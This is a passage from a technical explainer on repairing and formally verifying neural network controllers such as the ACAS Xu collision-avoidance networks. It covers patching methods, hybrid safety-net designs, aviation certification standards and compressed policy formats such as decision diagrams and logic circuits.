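| The ten slices | correct at every point | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 |
| 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices | 290 still wrong | 216 still wrong |
| 5,466 inputs that were right before | 0 now wrong | 650 now wrong |
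| Time | 21 seconds | stopped after 78 minutes |

Fine-tuning fixed slightly more of the other counterexamples, but it broke 12% of the inputs the network had handled correctly. The provable repair broke none of those tested, although the method doesn't guarantee this. On an image classifier, provable repair corrected all 752 images in the repair set but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 points for fine-tuning.

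The guarantee for the ACAS Xu network covers only the ten slices. Since 290 known counterexamples remain, the repaired network still violates property 8.

### Patches that leave the rest alone

A patch is an extra piece added to the network that changes the output only near the fault. For the three-node function, engineers could add

−5·ReLU(x − 0.4) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6).

This is zero below 0.4 and above 0.6, and it halves the spike in between. The rule holds, and nothing changes outside that interval.

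REASSURE, which Fu and Li published in 2022, builds small patch networks like this around faulty regions of larger networks. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tested it on a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. A verifier listed the regions in which the network made an unsafe decision, and REASSURE patched them so that the car brakes fully. The patches changed the output in only 1.2% of states, but they added 2,350 parameters, which matters if the network is meant to fit on small hardware. The verifier could not process a network with such patches, so there is no proof that the repaired controller is safe.

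### Finding the decision that caused the crash

All these repairs require knowing which decisions are wrong, which can be hard to tell in a closed loop. Suppose a car makes one decision per second and can brake at 10 m/s². It is 45 m behind a slower car and closing at 20 m/s, and its controller never brakes. The gap is 25 m after one second and 5 m after two, and the cars collide in the third second. Braking at 5 m is too late, because the gap would still shrink by 15 m in the next second. If the car brakes at 25 m, the gap is 10 m one second later and the closing speed is 10 m/s. If it brakes again, it stops closing with 5 m to spare. The repair therefore has to change the decision at 25 m, although the analysis finds the collision only in the third second.

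Kresse and colleagues automate this reasoning in a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take a single action in each. Theirs are "weightless" controllers, which compute with small Boolean lookup tables instead of weighted sums. The repair goes as follows:

1. **Go forwards.** Run a forward reachability analysis from all permitted starting states, and stop when an unsafe state appears.
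2. **Look for another action.** From the states just before the failure, try other actions. An action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action, up to the time of the failure.
3. **Go back if necessary.** If no action works, move one step earlier and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer. The program can also record states from which no available action avoids a crash, so that later searches stop before reaching them.
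4. **Combine the repairs.** Each failure produces a list of acceptable action sequences. A solver picks one action per cell so that every failure has a working sequence, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If one failure requires steering left in a cell and another requires steering right, the program goes further back for one of them.
5. **Check again.** Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect, because the system may now reach states it didn't reach before.

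In the example, step 3 marks the state at 5 m as lost, and the repair is to brake at 25 m and again at 10 m.

The finished repair is a list of cells, each with a correction that the circuit adds to the controller's output. In every other cell, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original. Although each correction is local, it changes the path the system follows afterward. The repeated forward analysis covers these new paths.

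Unlike retraining, this loop always ends, because a finite number of cells and actions allows only finitely many controllers, and the constraints from each failure rule out the controller that caused it. Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe from all the starting states for the period analysed, or for all time if the set of reachable states stops growing. ReachECO can also return "unknown", which may mean that no repair exists, that the over-approximation is too coarse, that the program tried too few actions, or that the solver ran out of time.

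### How much the repair changes

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on five cruise controllers that start within 100 m of the car in front. The relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², about ten times gravity, so this is a test problem, not a realistic model of a car. Before the repair, the controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. Afterwards none crashed, and the analysis proved all five safe for all time.

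They measured the size of a repair in two ways. "States changed" is the share of states in which the controller's output differs from the original by more than 0.000001, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Average change" is the mean size of the difference. All the methods in this table knew in advance from which states a crash is unavoidable:

| Repair | Controller | Proved safe | Time | States changed | Average change |
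|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | weightless | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining | weightless | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining | ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | ReLU network | not checked | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |

Retraining used the failures, labelled with full braking, and 100,000 safe decisions by the original controller. It still changed the weightless controllers' output in almost every state, though this figure exaggerates the effect because the threshold of 0.000001 counts differences far too small to matter. On average, retraining changed these controllers' output nine times as much as ReachECO did. It changed the ReLU networks' output in nearly half of all states, but the average change was no larger than ReachECO's on the weightless controllers. The REASSURE figures come from a single network that crashed less often than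 most of the weightless controllers, so part of REASSURE's advantage may come from having less to repair.

ReachECO can also work without information about which states are lost. With full braking as the only alternative, it takes 19 seconds and changes 12.6% of states. Fine-tuning with a reward for keeping a distance doesn't need this information either, but it failed to eliminate crashes in any of five attempts.

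In the Car2D test, a car must steer past two obstacles. The original controller caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3%, but the forward analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulated runs almost never entered some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there that the runs missed, or the collision may exist only in the over-approximation.

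A third test involves a spacecraft that must stay below a speed limit as it approaches a dock. The analysis covered more than 850 steps and took 15 to 65 minutes for each of three controllers. One needed no changes and another needed five. The third broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region and needed changes in 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

The systems in these tests have two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. The controllers were trained by trial and error, not distilled, so they had no source policy, and each repaired controller was compared with the faulty one. The tests therefore show how well a repair preserves a controller's existing behaviour, but not how it affects fidelity to a source policy. For a distilled controller, the solver in step 4 could choose the source's action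 whenever it is among the safe ones. If it is not among them in some cell, the source's action has no proof of safety there either.

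## What can be deployed if some disagreements remain?

A network that is wrong in places can still be useful if engineers know where those places are. The aircraft can run the network wherever it matches the table and look up the answer in a stored piece of the table everywhere else. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid controller of this kind and calls the stored piece the safety net. Unlike repair, this approach doesn't change the network, so correcting one advisory can't disturb another.

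They started from a 4 GB version of the ACAS Xu table. They considered only encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation (τ = 0), so the ownship has to avoid the intruder by turning.

### Checking every cell of the table

Irfan and colleagues compared networks with a table only in boxes where the table gives a single advisory, which left out the borders between advisories. Damour and colleagues check every cell of the table, including those borders. A cell is the box between neighbouring grid points, so it has eight corners if the state has three variables and 32 if it has five.

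The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at a corner of the box. If the table gives "weak left" at every corner, the network must give "weak left" throughout the box. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either anywhere in the box.

The method has four steps:

1. **Run a fast verifier on every box.** DeepPoly uses an over-approximation, so it either proves that the network passes or returns "unknown".
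2. **Run an exact solver on the unknown boxes.** Damour and colleagues used Reluplex and a similar program called Planet.
3. **List the boxes in which the network fails.** The aircraft stores this list and the table's contents for these boxes.
4. **Check the list in flight.** Each time the aircraft needs an advisory, a small program finds the box that contains the current state. If the box is on the list, the aircraft uses the table. Otherwise it runs the network.

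For the safety net, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 ft per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left three variables and 304,000 boxes. They tested the networks that Katz and colleagues had examined and two new designs, one with layers of 50 nodes and one whose layers shrink from 128 nodes to 16. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per design, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly settled the boxes where the advisories' costs are far apart. The exact solvers were needed for the areas where the system orders a turn, because the costs there are close together.

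Damour and colleagues measured the new networks' fidelity on the whole table, the same data the networks were trained on. This suits networks that are meant to memorise the table, and the box check covers the points in between. In most machine learning, testing on the training data would be a mistake because it rewards memorisation.

### How much of the table the aircraft has to keep

Each failed box is stored as two opposite corners with three four-byte coordinates each, for a total of 24 bytes. The list for the older networks takes up 974 kB, so it holds about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of all boxes. The list for each new design takes up about 4 kB and holds about 170.

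Later results from the same group are less favourable. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from an AI research institute in Toulouse, covers the older networks and three newer types, and extends the check to all speeds:

| Networks | Fixed speeds: passed | Time | All speeds: passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older networks | 84% | 5 days | no result | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
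| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | no result | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The last name matches a software library for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, which would explain why these networks are so quick to check.

Even the best of the newer types leaves about 18,000 of the 304,000 boxes unproven, about a hundred times as many as the 2021 figures imply. The two studies may have used different networks, and the later count may include boxes that the solvers left undecided. Undecided boxes also have to go into the safety net, so the later figures are safer for estimating memory.

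There are about 36.8 million boxes across all speeds. (The 2021 paper's figure can be read as 36.8 billion, but ANITI's counts and percentages confirm 36.8 million.) The "adversarial" networks pass in 34.35 million of them, which leaves 2.4 million for the safety net.

- **The list.** At 40 bytes for a box with five variables, it takes 97 MB. A map with one bit for every box in the table, set to 1 if the box failed, takes only 4.6 MB.
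- **The scores.** The 24 or 40 bytes per box cover only its position, so the table's scores come on top. No two boxes have the same lower corner, so 2.4 million boxes involve at least 2.4 million grid points. With five scores of two bytes each, that is at least 24 MB, and more if the boxes are scattered.

The total is at least 29 MB for τ = 0 alone, and the 45 ACAS Xu networks cover nine values of τ. If each of the other eight values needed as much, the safety net would take about 260 MB, more than twice the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough. The other values may need less, since the table should contain fewer turn advisories when the aircraft have more time. Storing only the advisories would also save most of the space, but ACAS Xu needs the scores as well.

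The fixed-speed results can't replace the full check. Damour and colleagues chose those speeds because they usually give the worst case, and found that slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories. But most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, including the tail chase, involved a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. A safety net for 438 and 414 ft per second doesn't cover these encounters. A safety net for all speeds would replace any advisory in the tail chase that the table doesn't give in that box, but this would prevent the collision only if the table itself avoids it.

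### Does the hybrid match the table exactly?

Damour and colleagues' system gives exactly the same outputs as the table wherever the table gives the same advisory at every corner of a box, which is the case in 87% of the boxes at the fixed speeds. In the other 13%, the requirement is weaker than an exact match, although Damour and colleagues write that the outputs will be exactly the same.

Suppose two neighbouring grid points are at distances of 4,000 and 5,000 ft, and the table gives "strong left" at the first and "clear of conflict" at the second. By the nearest-point rule, the table switches at 4,500 ft. A network that switches at 4,050 ft also passes, although it disagrees with the table over 450 ft. If the aircraft fly towards each other at the fixed speeds, they close at 852 ft per second and cross this stretch in about half a second. If the ownship is overtaking the intruder, they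 close at only 24 ft per second, and the network advises the turn 19 seconds later than the table does.

Some disagreement at the borders is unavoidable with a continuous network, and the box check confines it to cells that contain a border. But a wrong choice can matter most at the borders. If the corners of a box include both "strong left" and "strong right", the network may give either. In the closed-loop analysis of HorizontalCAS, repeated reversals between these two made it impossible to rule out collisions.

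The comparison also depends on the rule for choosing an advisory between the table's grid points. Damour and colleagues accept an advisory if the table gives it at one of the box's corners, which suits the nearest-point rule. With linear interpolation, the correct advisory inside a box may not be the best one at any corner, and the check would reject a network for giving it.

The check covers one state at a time, so it doesn't guarantee the same advisory once ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states. In a hybrid, one possible state may lie in a box that uses the network and another in a box that uses the table, so the average mixes costs from both. Training with an asymmetric loss, as Julian and colleagues did, widens the gap between the network's best cost and the rest, which would give the network's states too much influence on the average. A stricter check could also require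 every cost to stay within a tolerance of the table's, but more boxes would then fail.

### A list of exceptions

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske et al., 2024) describes a safety net that researchers at the German Aerospace Center built for openCAS, an open-source implementation of ACAS X. The safety net is a sparse lookup table that stores only the points at which the neural networks are known to fail. The researchers supply a general data format for such tables and algorithms that fill and organise them for quick access in flight. They also built the Advisory Viewer, a program that displays the networks' advisories over any two variables while the user adjusts the others, so engineers can look for irregularities by eye.

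Christensen and colleagues present the result as a framework for "100 % assurance of small neural networks". A list of points can provide that assurance only at those points. Between them, the network might still spike as the three-node function does.

The gap disappears if the aircraft rounds each state to the nearest grid point before it runs the network. The network then receives only grid points, so engineers can check every possible input by running the network, without a solver. After that check, the network and its list of exceptions give the same advisory as a nearest-point table in every state, including at the borders.

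The early network of Julian and colleagues changed the best action in 2.07% of 120 million grid states, or about 2.5 million exceptions. Each exception needs 27 bits to identify the state and three to specify one of five advisories, so it fits in four bytes and the whole list fits in 10 MB. The network takes another 2.4 MB, so the total is a little over 12 MB.

The system reproduces the table's advisories, including any mistakes, but not its scores. A plain list of all 120 million advisories, at three bits each, would do the same in only 45 MB. Rounding also gives up any benefit from the network's smoother interpolation.

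### The table as a requirement

Copying the table's mistakes may nevertheless make approval easier. An aircraft manufacturer must show an aviation authority that each safety-critical system complies with the rules, usually by following industry standards that the authority accepts. One such standard, ED-275 from the European organisation EUROCAE, covers ACAS Xu and includes the lookup tables. Authorities have already accepted the tables, including their small collision risk, so a manufacturer can rely on that decision if its controller provably matches the tables.

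This is why Damour and colleagues use the table as the requirement. They consider the ten properties of Katz and colleagues insufficient for certification because those properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. The same reasoning disadvantages a safer network. If a network avoids collisions that the table does not, it departs from the requirement, and its developers need a new argument that the departures are acceptable.

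Damour and colleagues set out their argument as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that uses evidence to justify a claim about a system. It has five kinds of element:

| Element | Purpose | Example for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | what the developer has to show | engineers have found every situation in which the network gives a wrong advisory, and have dealt with it |
| Evidence | documents that support the claim | results of the box check |
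| Reasoning | how the evidence leads to the claim | the aircraft uses the table in every box that failed |
| Backing | why the reasoning is reliable | grounds for trusting the solver's verdicts |
| Defeater | a circumstance in which the claim may be false | matching the standard's table may not be enough to show that the system conforms |

The full case has about 120 elements, which cover the system's requirements, the network, the safety net and the switch between them. It includes an argument that the controller meets its requirements and another that its developers worked in a disciplined way that makes errors unlikely.

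Even if the table is the requirement and the hybrid provably meets it, Damour and colleagues add simulations that compare the hybrid with the real table in encounters of every geometry. They do this because engineers can trace each part of ordinary software to a requirement but can't do the same with a network's weights, so authorities may want more assurance that the verified properties are correct and complete.

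The box check allows disagreements at the borders, ignores the averaging over possible states, and doesn't follow the aircraft as it passes from a box that uses the network to one that uses the table. Simulation tests all three together. Running the hybrid and the table through the collisions that Bak and Tran found would be a more demanding test than adding random encounters, which rarely produce them.

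Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned this kind of argument into reusable patterns and applied them to ACAS Xu. They wrote the patterns to fit a machine learning standard that was still a draft, and warned that parts of the argument may have to change once the final version appears.

### From the checked network to the program on board

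A solver's proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but the aircraft runs a program on a particular processor, so the proof is useful only if the program behaves like the function.

Aviation engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. Requirements lead down one side to the finished components, and tests lead up the other side to check them against the requirements. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a version for machine learning that adds a second dip and so forms a W. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, developed it with Daedalean, a company that builds flight control software. Its steps are as follows:

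1. Derive the requirements for the network from those for the whole system.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Choose the network designs and the measures of success, then train the network.
4. Test the trained network on separate data, and study how it fails.
5. Convert the network into a program for the aircraft's hardware.
6. Check that the program still has the properties established in step 4, and that it is fast and small enough.
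7. Check independently that the developers used the data correctly throughout.
8. Test the complete system against its requirements.

Some of these steps suit table compression unusually well. For other networks, developers have only a sample of the inputs the network will receive and have to argue that it is representative, but a table lists the desired answer at every grid point. The separate test data of step 4 make little sense when the network is supposed to learn the whole table, so the box check has to replace them.

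Rounding becomes a concern in step 6. ACETONE, a tool developed by ANITI, turns a trained network into C code simple enough to analyse. In tests, the code's outputs differed from the original network's by about a millionth. By the 2ε rule, a difference of that size can change the advisory only where two costs are within two millionths of each other. Engineers can allow for this in the box check by requiring the best permitted advisory to beat every forbidden one by more than 2ε. Any proof then also holds for the program, provided ε is a true upper limit on the difference and not just the largest one seen in tests.

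The program must also finish in time. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, ACETONE's code took 534,000 processor cycles when measured, while a worst-case analysis gave an upper limit of 6.1 million. The two numbers come from different processors, so their ratio doesn't show how cautious the limit is. The limit also depends on how the code is written. For the same network and processor, it was six times as high for code from another tool, Keras2c. Keras2c's code selects each layer in a way that the analysis can't determine, so the analysis uses the slowest layer's time for every layer.

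### Where the aviation standards stand

No established process yet exists for certifying a system like this. The main current standards are ARP4754A for whole systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. They assume that developers derive a system from requirements, whereas a network is learned from data, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

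The standard meant to fill the gap is called ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE International, a US-based engineering organisation. The two organisations run a joint committee, known as WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

ED-324 is running late. The committee has existed since 2019, and the draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Three companion reports are due by the end of June 2027: one with supporting information, one on use cases, and one on what the standard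 lacks for reinforcement learning.

A published standard helps a manufacturer only if the authorities accept it, and EASA is still writing its own rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a framework that can later extend to other areas of aviation. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

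These general standards also have to be written into the rules for particular kinds of aircraft and operations. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to do this. EASA had not yet issued it when Ryan wrote in September.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) set out the evidence it expects. Developers should show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared *operational domain*, the range of conditions for which they designed it. The evidence includes robustness tests, data controls, and monitoring in service. Werner and colleagues developed a procedure for defining such a domain and applied it to PyCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. For the ACAS Xu networks, the domain is at least easy to state,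 because the table fixes the range of every input.

EASA also notes that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements. This problem is much smaller for a network that imitates a table than for one that recognises aircraft in camera images, because the table already specifies an answer for every listed state. This makes table compression one of the easier cases for the new rules.

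The rules will apply to ACAS Xu differently depending on what the aircraft does with an advisory. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that cooperates with a person and acts under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). A system that only displays advisories to a remote pilot would probably be Level 1. A drone that turns by itself could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on whether someone supervises it.

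The 2025 proposal is about systems that assist or work with people, so it may not cover a drone that avoids collisions entirely on its own. EASA's guidance has only begun to address that case. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August.

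## Would a different kind of compressed policy be easier to check?

A different kind of compressed policy would be easier to check if the controller has few inputs. A ReLU network is hard to compare with a table because it also has outputs between the grid points, and its advisory can change anywhere. Engineers can instead restrict the network to a finite set of inputs, or replace it with a smaller table, a graph or a logic circuit. These alternatives may use more memory, run more slowly, or lose the scores or the network's smooth interpolation.

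### Rounding the inputs

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) keep the network but round each input to the nearest grid point in the table before passing it to the network. Running the network on every grid point then checks every possible input. Bak and Tran use the same property in their backward search.

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the ACAS Xu training data, which its owners withheld for regulatory reasons. They extended the open-source HorizontalCAS code to several aircraft speeds instead, and trained two networks on the resulting table. Its grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes

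32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states.

| | Five layers of 50 nodes | Seven layers of 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Time to run all 860,672 states | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Time to check property 9 (60 states) | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Time to check property 9 without rounding, using the verifier ReluVal | 0.62 s | 171 s |

Engineers can list all of the roughly 12,600 states in which the larger network disagrees with its table. They can also run the check on the aircraft's own software, so errors in the computer's arithmetic cannot invalidate the result.

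Rounding adds only about 2% to the running time, but it loses resolution. The 41 directions are nine degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 785 ft sideways at a distance of 10,000 ft. A nearest-point table has the same error. A finer grid would reduce the error and recover some of the network's interpolation. Halving the spacing of all five variables gives 63 × 81 × 81 × 7 × 7 states, or about 20 million, which the larger network could process in about 20 seconds.

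Rounding the numbers inside a network, called quantization, may make it harder to verify. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard for specifications about binary numbers, whereas verifying an ordinary network is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. If there are few enough possible rounded inputs, engineers can avoid this difficulty by running the network on all of them.

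### Folding the table

In their 2016 study, Julian and colleagues also compressed the ACAS Xu table without a network, using a method they call origami compression:

1. Split the table into 25 smaller tables, one for each combination of previous and next advisory.
2. For each combination of the other five variables, subtract the lowest score across all values of τ. Store these lowest scores separately.
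3. Compare what remains of the 25 tables in pairs, including mirror images with left and right swapped. If two are similar enough, keep only one.

Two tables count as similar if the standard deviation of the differences between them, divided by their average range, is below a chosen tolerance.

| | Size | Best action changed | Near mid-air collision | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | | 0.0001546 | 0.555 |
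| Tolerance 0.0003 | 813 MB | 0.34% | 0.0001545 | 0.555 |
| Tolerance 0.002 | 493 MB | 0.36% | 0.0001545 | 0.556 |
| Tolerance 0.003 | 447 MB | 5.98% | 0.0001296 | 0.653 |
| Tolerance 0.03 | 173 MB | 11.61% | 0.0001554 | 0.626 |
| Network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 0.0001272 | 0.531 |

At the two strictest settings, folding preserves the best action more often than the network does, but it needs at least 200 times as much memory. Even the smallest folded table exceeds the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough. Raising the tolerance from 0.002 to 0.003 saves only 9% of the memory and changes the best action 17 times as often. At 0.003, near mid-air collisions become 16% rarer, but the system alerts 18% more often than the original.

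The tolerance doesn't limit the error in any single state. Each of the 25 tables has about 24 million entries. If two of them differ by their full range in one entry and agree in all the others, the measure is 1/√24,000,000 ≈ 0.0002, which passes even the strictest setting. An entry-by-entry comparison of the folded table with the original would expose such an error, and under the nearest-point rule this comparison covers every input.

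Folding the table also took only 92 seconds, compared with four days to train the network. A lookup in the folded table takes about 30% longer than in the original. Running the network took about 100 times as long as a lookup, or about 25 times with optimised code.

### Sharing decisions in a graph

A *binary decision diagram* stores a table as a graph of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an aircraft should turn if an intruder is at the same altitude and is either close or fast. The table has eight entries:

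| Close? | Fast? | Different altitude | Same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | straight | straight |
| no | yes | straight | turn |
| yes | no | straight | turn |
| yes | yes | straight | turn |

A tree that asks about distance, speed and altitude in that order contains seven questions. Three steps shrink it:

1. If the intruder is neither close nor fast, the answer is "straight" at any altitude, so the altitude question can go.
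2. The other three altitude questions lead to the same answers, so one copy can replace all three.
3. If the intruder is close, the speed question now leads to that shared altitude question either way, so it can go too.

Three questions remain. Tripakis (2019) illustrates decision diagrams with a formula of the same form.

For a fixed order of questions, every table has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, points out that this makes equivalence easy to test, because two policies are the same if and only if their diagrams are identical. To check a rule, a program combines the policy's diagram with one that describes violations. If the result is empty, the rule holds. For the rule "always turn at the same altitude", one path remains, a counterexample in which the intruder is neither close nor fast.

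Boniol and colleagues used such diagrams for their lossless re-encoding of the ACAS Xu advisories. Each table has about 90 million states, and numbering them takes 27 bits, so a lookup should need about 30 questions. A plain list of the advisories in all five tables, at three bits each, would take about 170 MB, and the diagrams save memory only if they are smaller than that. Both the list and the diagrams leave out the scores.

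The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the questions. For example, a diagram that tests whether two eight-bit numbers are equal needs 24 questions if it compares them bit by bit. If it reads the whole first number before the second, it has to distinguish all 256 possible values, which takes 255 questions for the first number alone.

A smaller representation can also be slower to use. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the most compact format for chess endgame tables also had the slowest lookups.

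### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree tests input values directly, for example whether the distance is below 4,000 ft. Each path through the tree defines a box of inputs that all receive the same action. Comparing a tree with a source network is therefore simpler than comparing two networks, because a verifier only has to check, for each box, whether the source network selects a different action anywhere in it.

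VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils a neural network into a tree. It uses the DAgger loop but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, since a small tree can't choose the right action in every state. The resulting trees performed as well as their source networks on three tasks. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a simplified game of Pong, another keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and a third, for a version of Atari Pong, is robust to small changes in its input. They did not prove that the trees match their source networks. Kresse and Lampert (2025) note in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* that the approach scales at least to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

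Julian and colleagues found that decision trees fitted the ACAS Xu table badly. Trees in general also cannot share a group of questions between branches, so they have to store a copy in each. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) build decision diagrams from a tree's questions, which lets branches share them. On standard benchmarks, decision diagrams that encode everything in bits are usually larger than trees. The combined format closed 88% of this gap on average, and in half of the cases it was no larger than the tree.

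### Training a logic circuit

Kresse and Lampert's *weightless controllers* replace weighted sums with small lookup tables. The controller compares each input with 63 thresholds and records a one for every threshold the input reaches. With thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, for example, an input of 25 becomes 1, 1, 0. The bits pass through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables, each reading six bits and returning one bit. The controller then counts the ones in each command's group of output bits to get that command's value.

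A lookup table has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training estimates how the output would change if the input bits were different. The finished controller is exactly a Boolean circuit. Its lookup tables need 64 bits each, or 16 kB in total, not counting the wiring between them. It computes an action in 20 to 30 nanoseconds on a small programmable chip.

The circuits performed about as well as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robots. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, they scored 7,500 and the networks scored 11,500, though a circuit with 16 times as many lookup tables per layer and finer inputs reached 10,300. These scores don't measure how closely a circuit can match a source policy, because the controllers learned by trial and error. Gradient descent could also train circuits to imitate a source policy, and Kresse and Lampert cite preliminary work that does this with similar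 circuits for discrete actions.

The inputs of a circuit of this kind fall into finitely many cells with one known action each, so checking it doesn't require bounding a network's outputs over continuous regions. Kresse and colleagues rely on this when ReachECO patches individual cells. Proving that two large circuits are equivalent can still be hard, because this problem is also coNP-complete.

| Policy | Size | Speed | Fidelity | How to check a match |
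|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Julian and colleagues | 2.4 MB | about 100 times slower than the table | 97.9% of grid states | search every region with a solver |
| Rounded inputs, Jia and Rinard | same as the network | 2% slower than the network | 96.9% to 98.5% of all inputs after rounding | run every grid state |
| Folded table, Julian and colleagues | 173 to 813 MB | 30% slower than the table | 88.4% to 99.7% of grid states | compare every entry |
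| Decision diagram, Boniol and colleagues | depends on the table and the order of questions | about 30 questions | all advisories, no scores | compare two graphs |
| Decision tree, Julian and colleagues | up to 100 MB | one question per level | below 94% of grid states | check every box |
| Weightless controller, Kresse and Lampert | 16 kB plus wiring | 20 to 30 nanoseconds | no source policy | search the circuit with a solver |

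The rows come from different tables, tasks and computers, so small differences between them mean little. For ACAS Xu, rounding the inputs looks like the best compromise, because it keeps the network's small size and scores while making every remaining disagreement easy to find.

### Where these options stop working

Running every state is practical only if there are few input variables. The following times assume ten values per variable and a million states per second, roughly the speed of Jia and Rinard's larger network:

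| Input variables | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 7 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

The simulated humanoid in Kresse and Lampert's tests has 376 input variables. A check could ignore the roughly 100 that their circuits leave unconnected, but the remaining 275 are still far too many to test every combination. Camera images are even harder to check this way, since a black-and-white image of just 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ possible versions.

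Trees and diagrams don't have to list every state, because one path can cover many. But they need tests that separate large groups of states, and a single pixel's value reveals little about where an obstacle is. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong avoided this problem by using a symbolic description of the game instead of the screen. A robot could use one network to estimate positions from its camera and a small, checkable policy to act on them. A proof about the small policy would then apply to the robot only as long as the estimates were accurate enough.

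Evidence about large robot policies that act directly on images comes mainly from trials. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) warns that such policies become harder to trust as they gain the complexity that makes them useful. Engineers can search for failures, a method called falsification, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

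The number of trials is often small. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* compares the retrained robot network with its original over 36 attempts each. The retrained network succeeded 18 times and the original 17. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 20 percentage points in the original's favour to 26 in the retrained network's. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 770 attempts with each network.

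Equal success rates also don't show that the two networks choose the same actions. To measure how closely their actions match, engineers can record the images the student receives during its runs and later feed them to the source. The source doesn't have to run on the robot or keep up with it, so this comparison works even for very large networks. But it can't rule out a dangerous disagreement in a scene that the trials didn't include.
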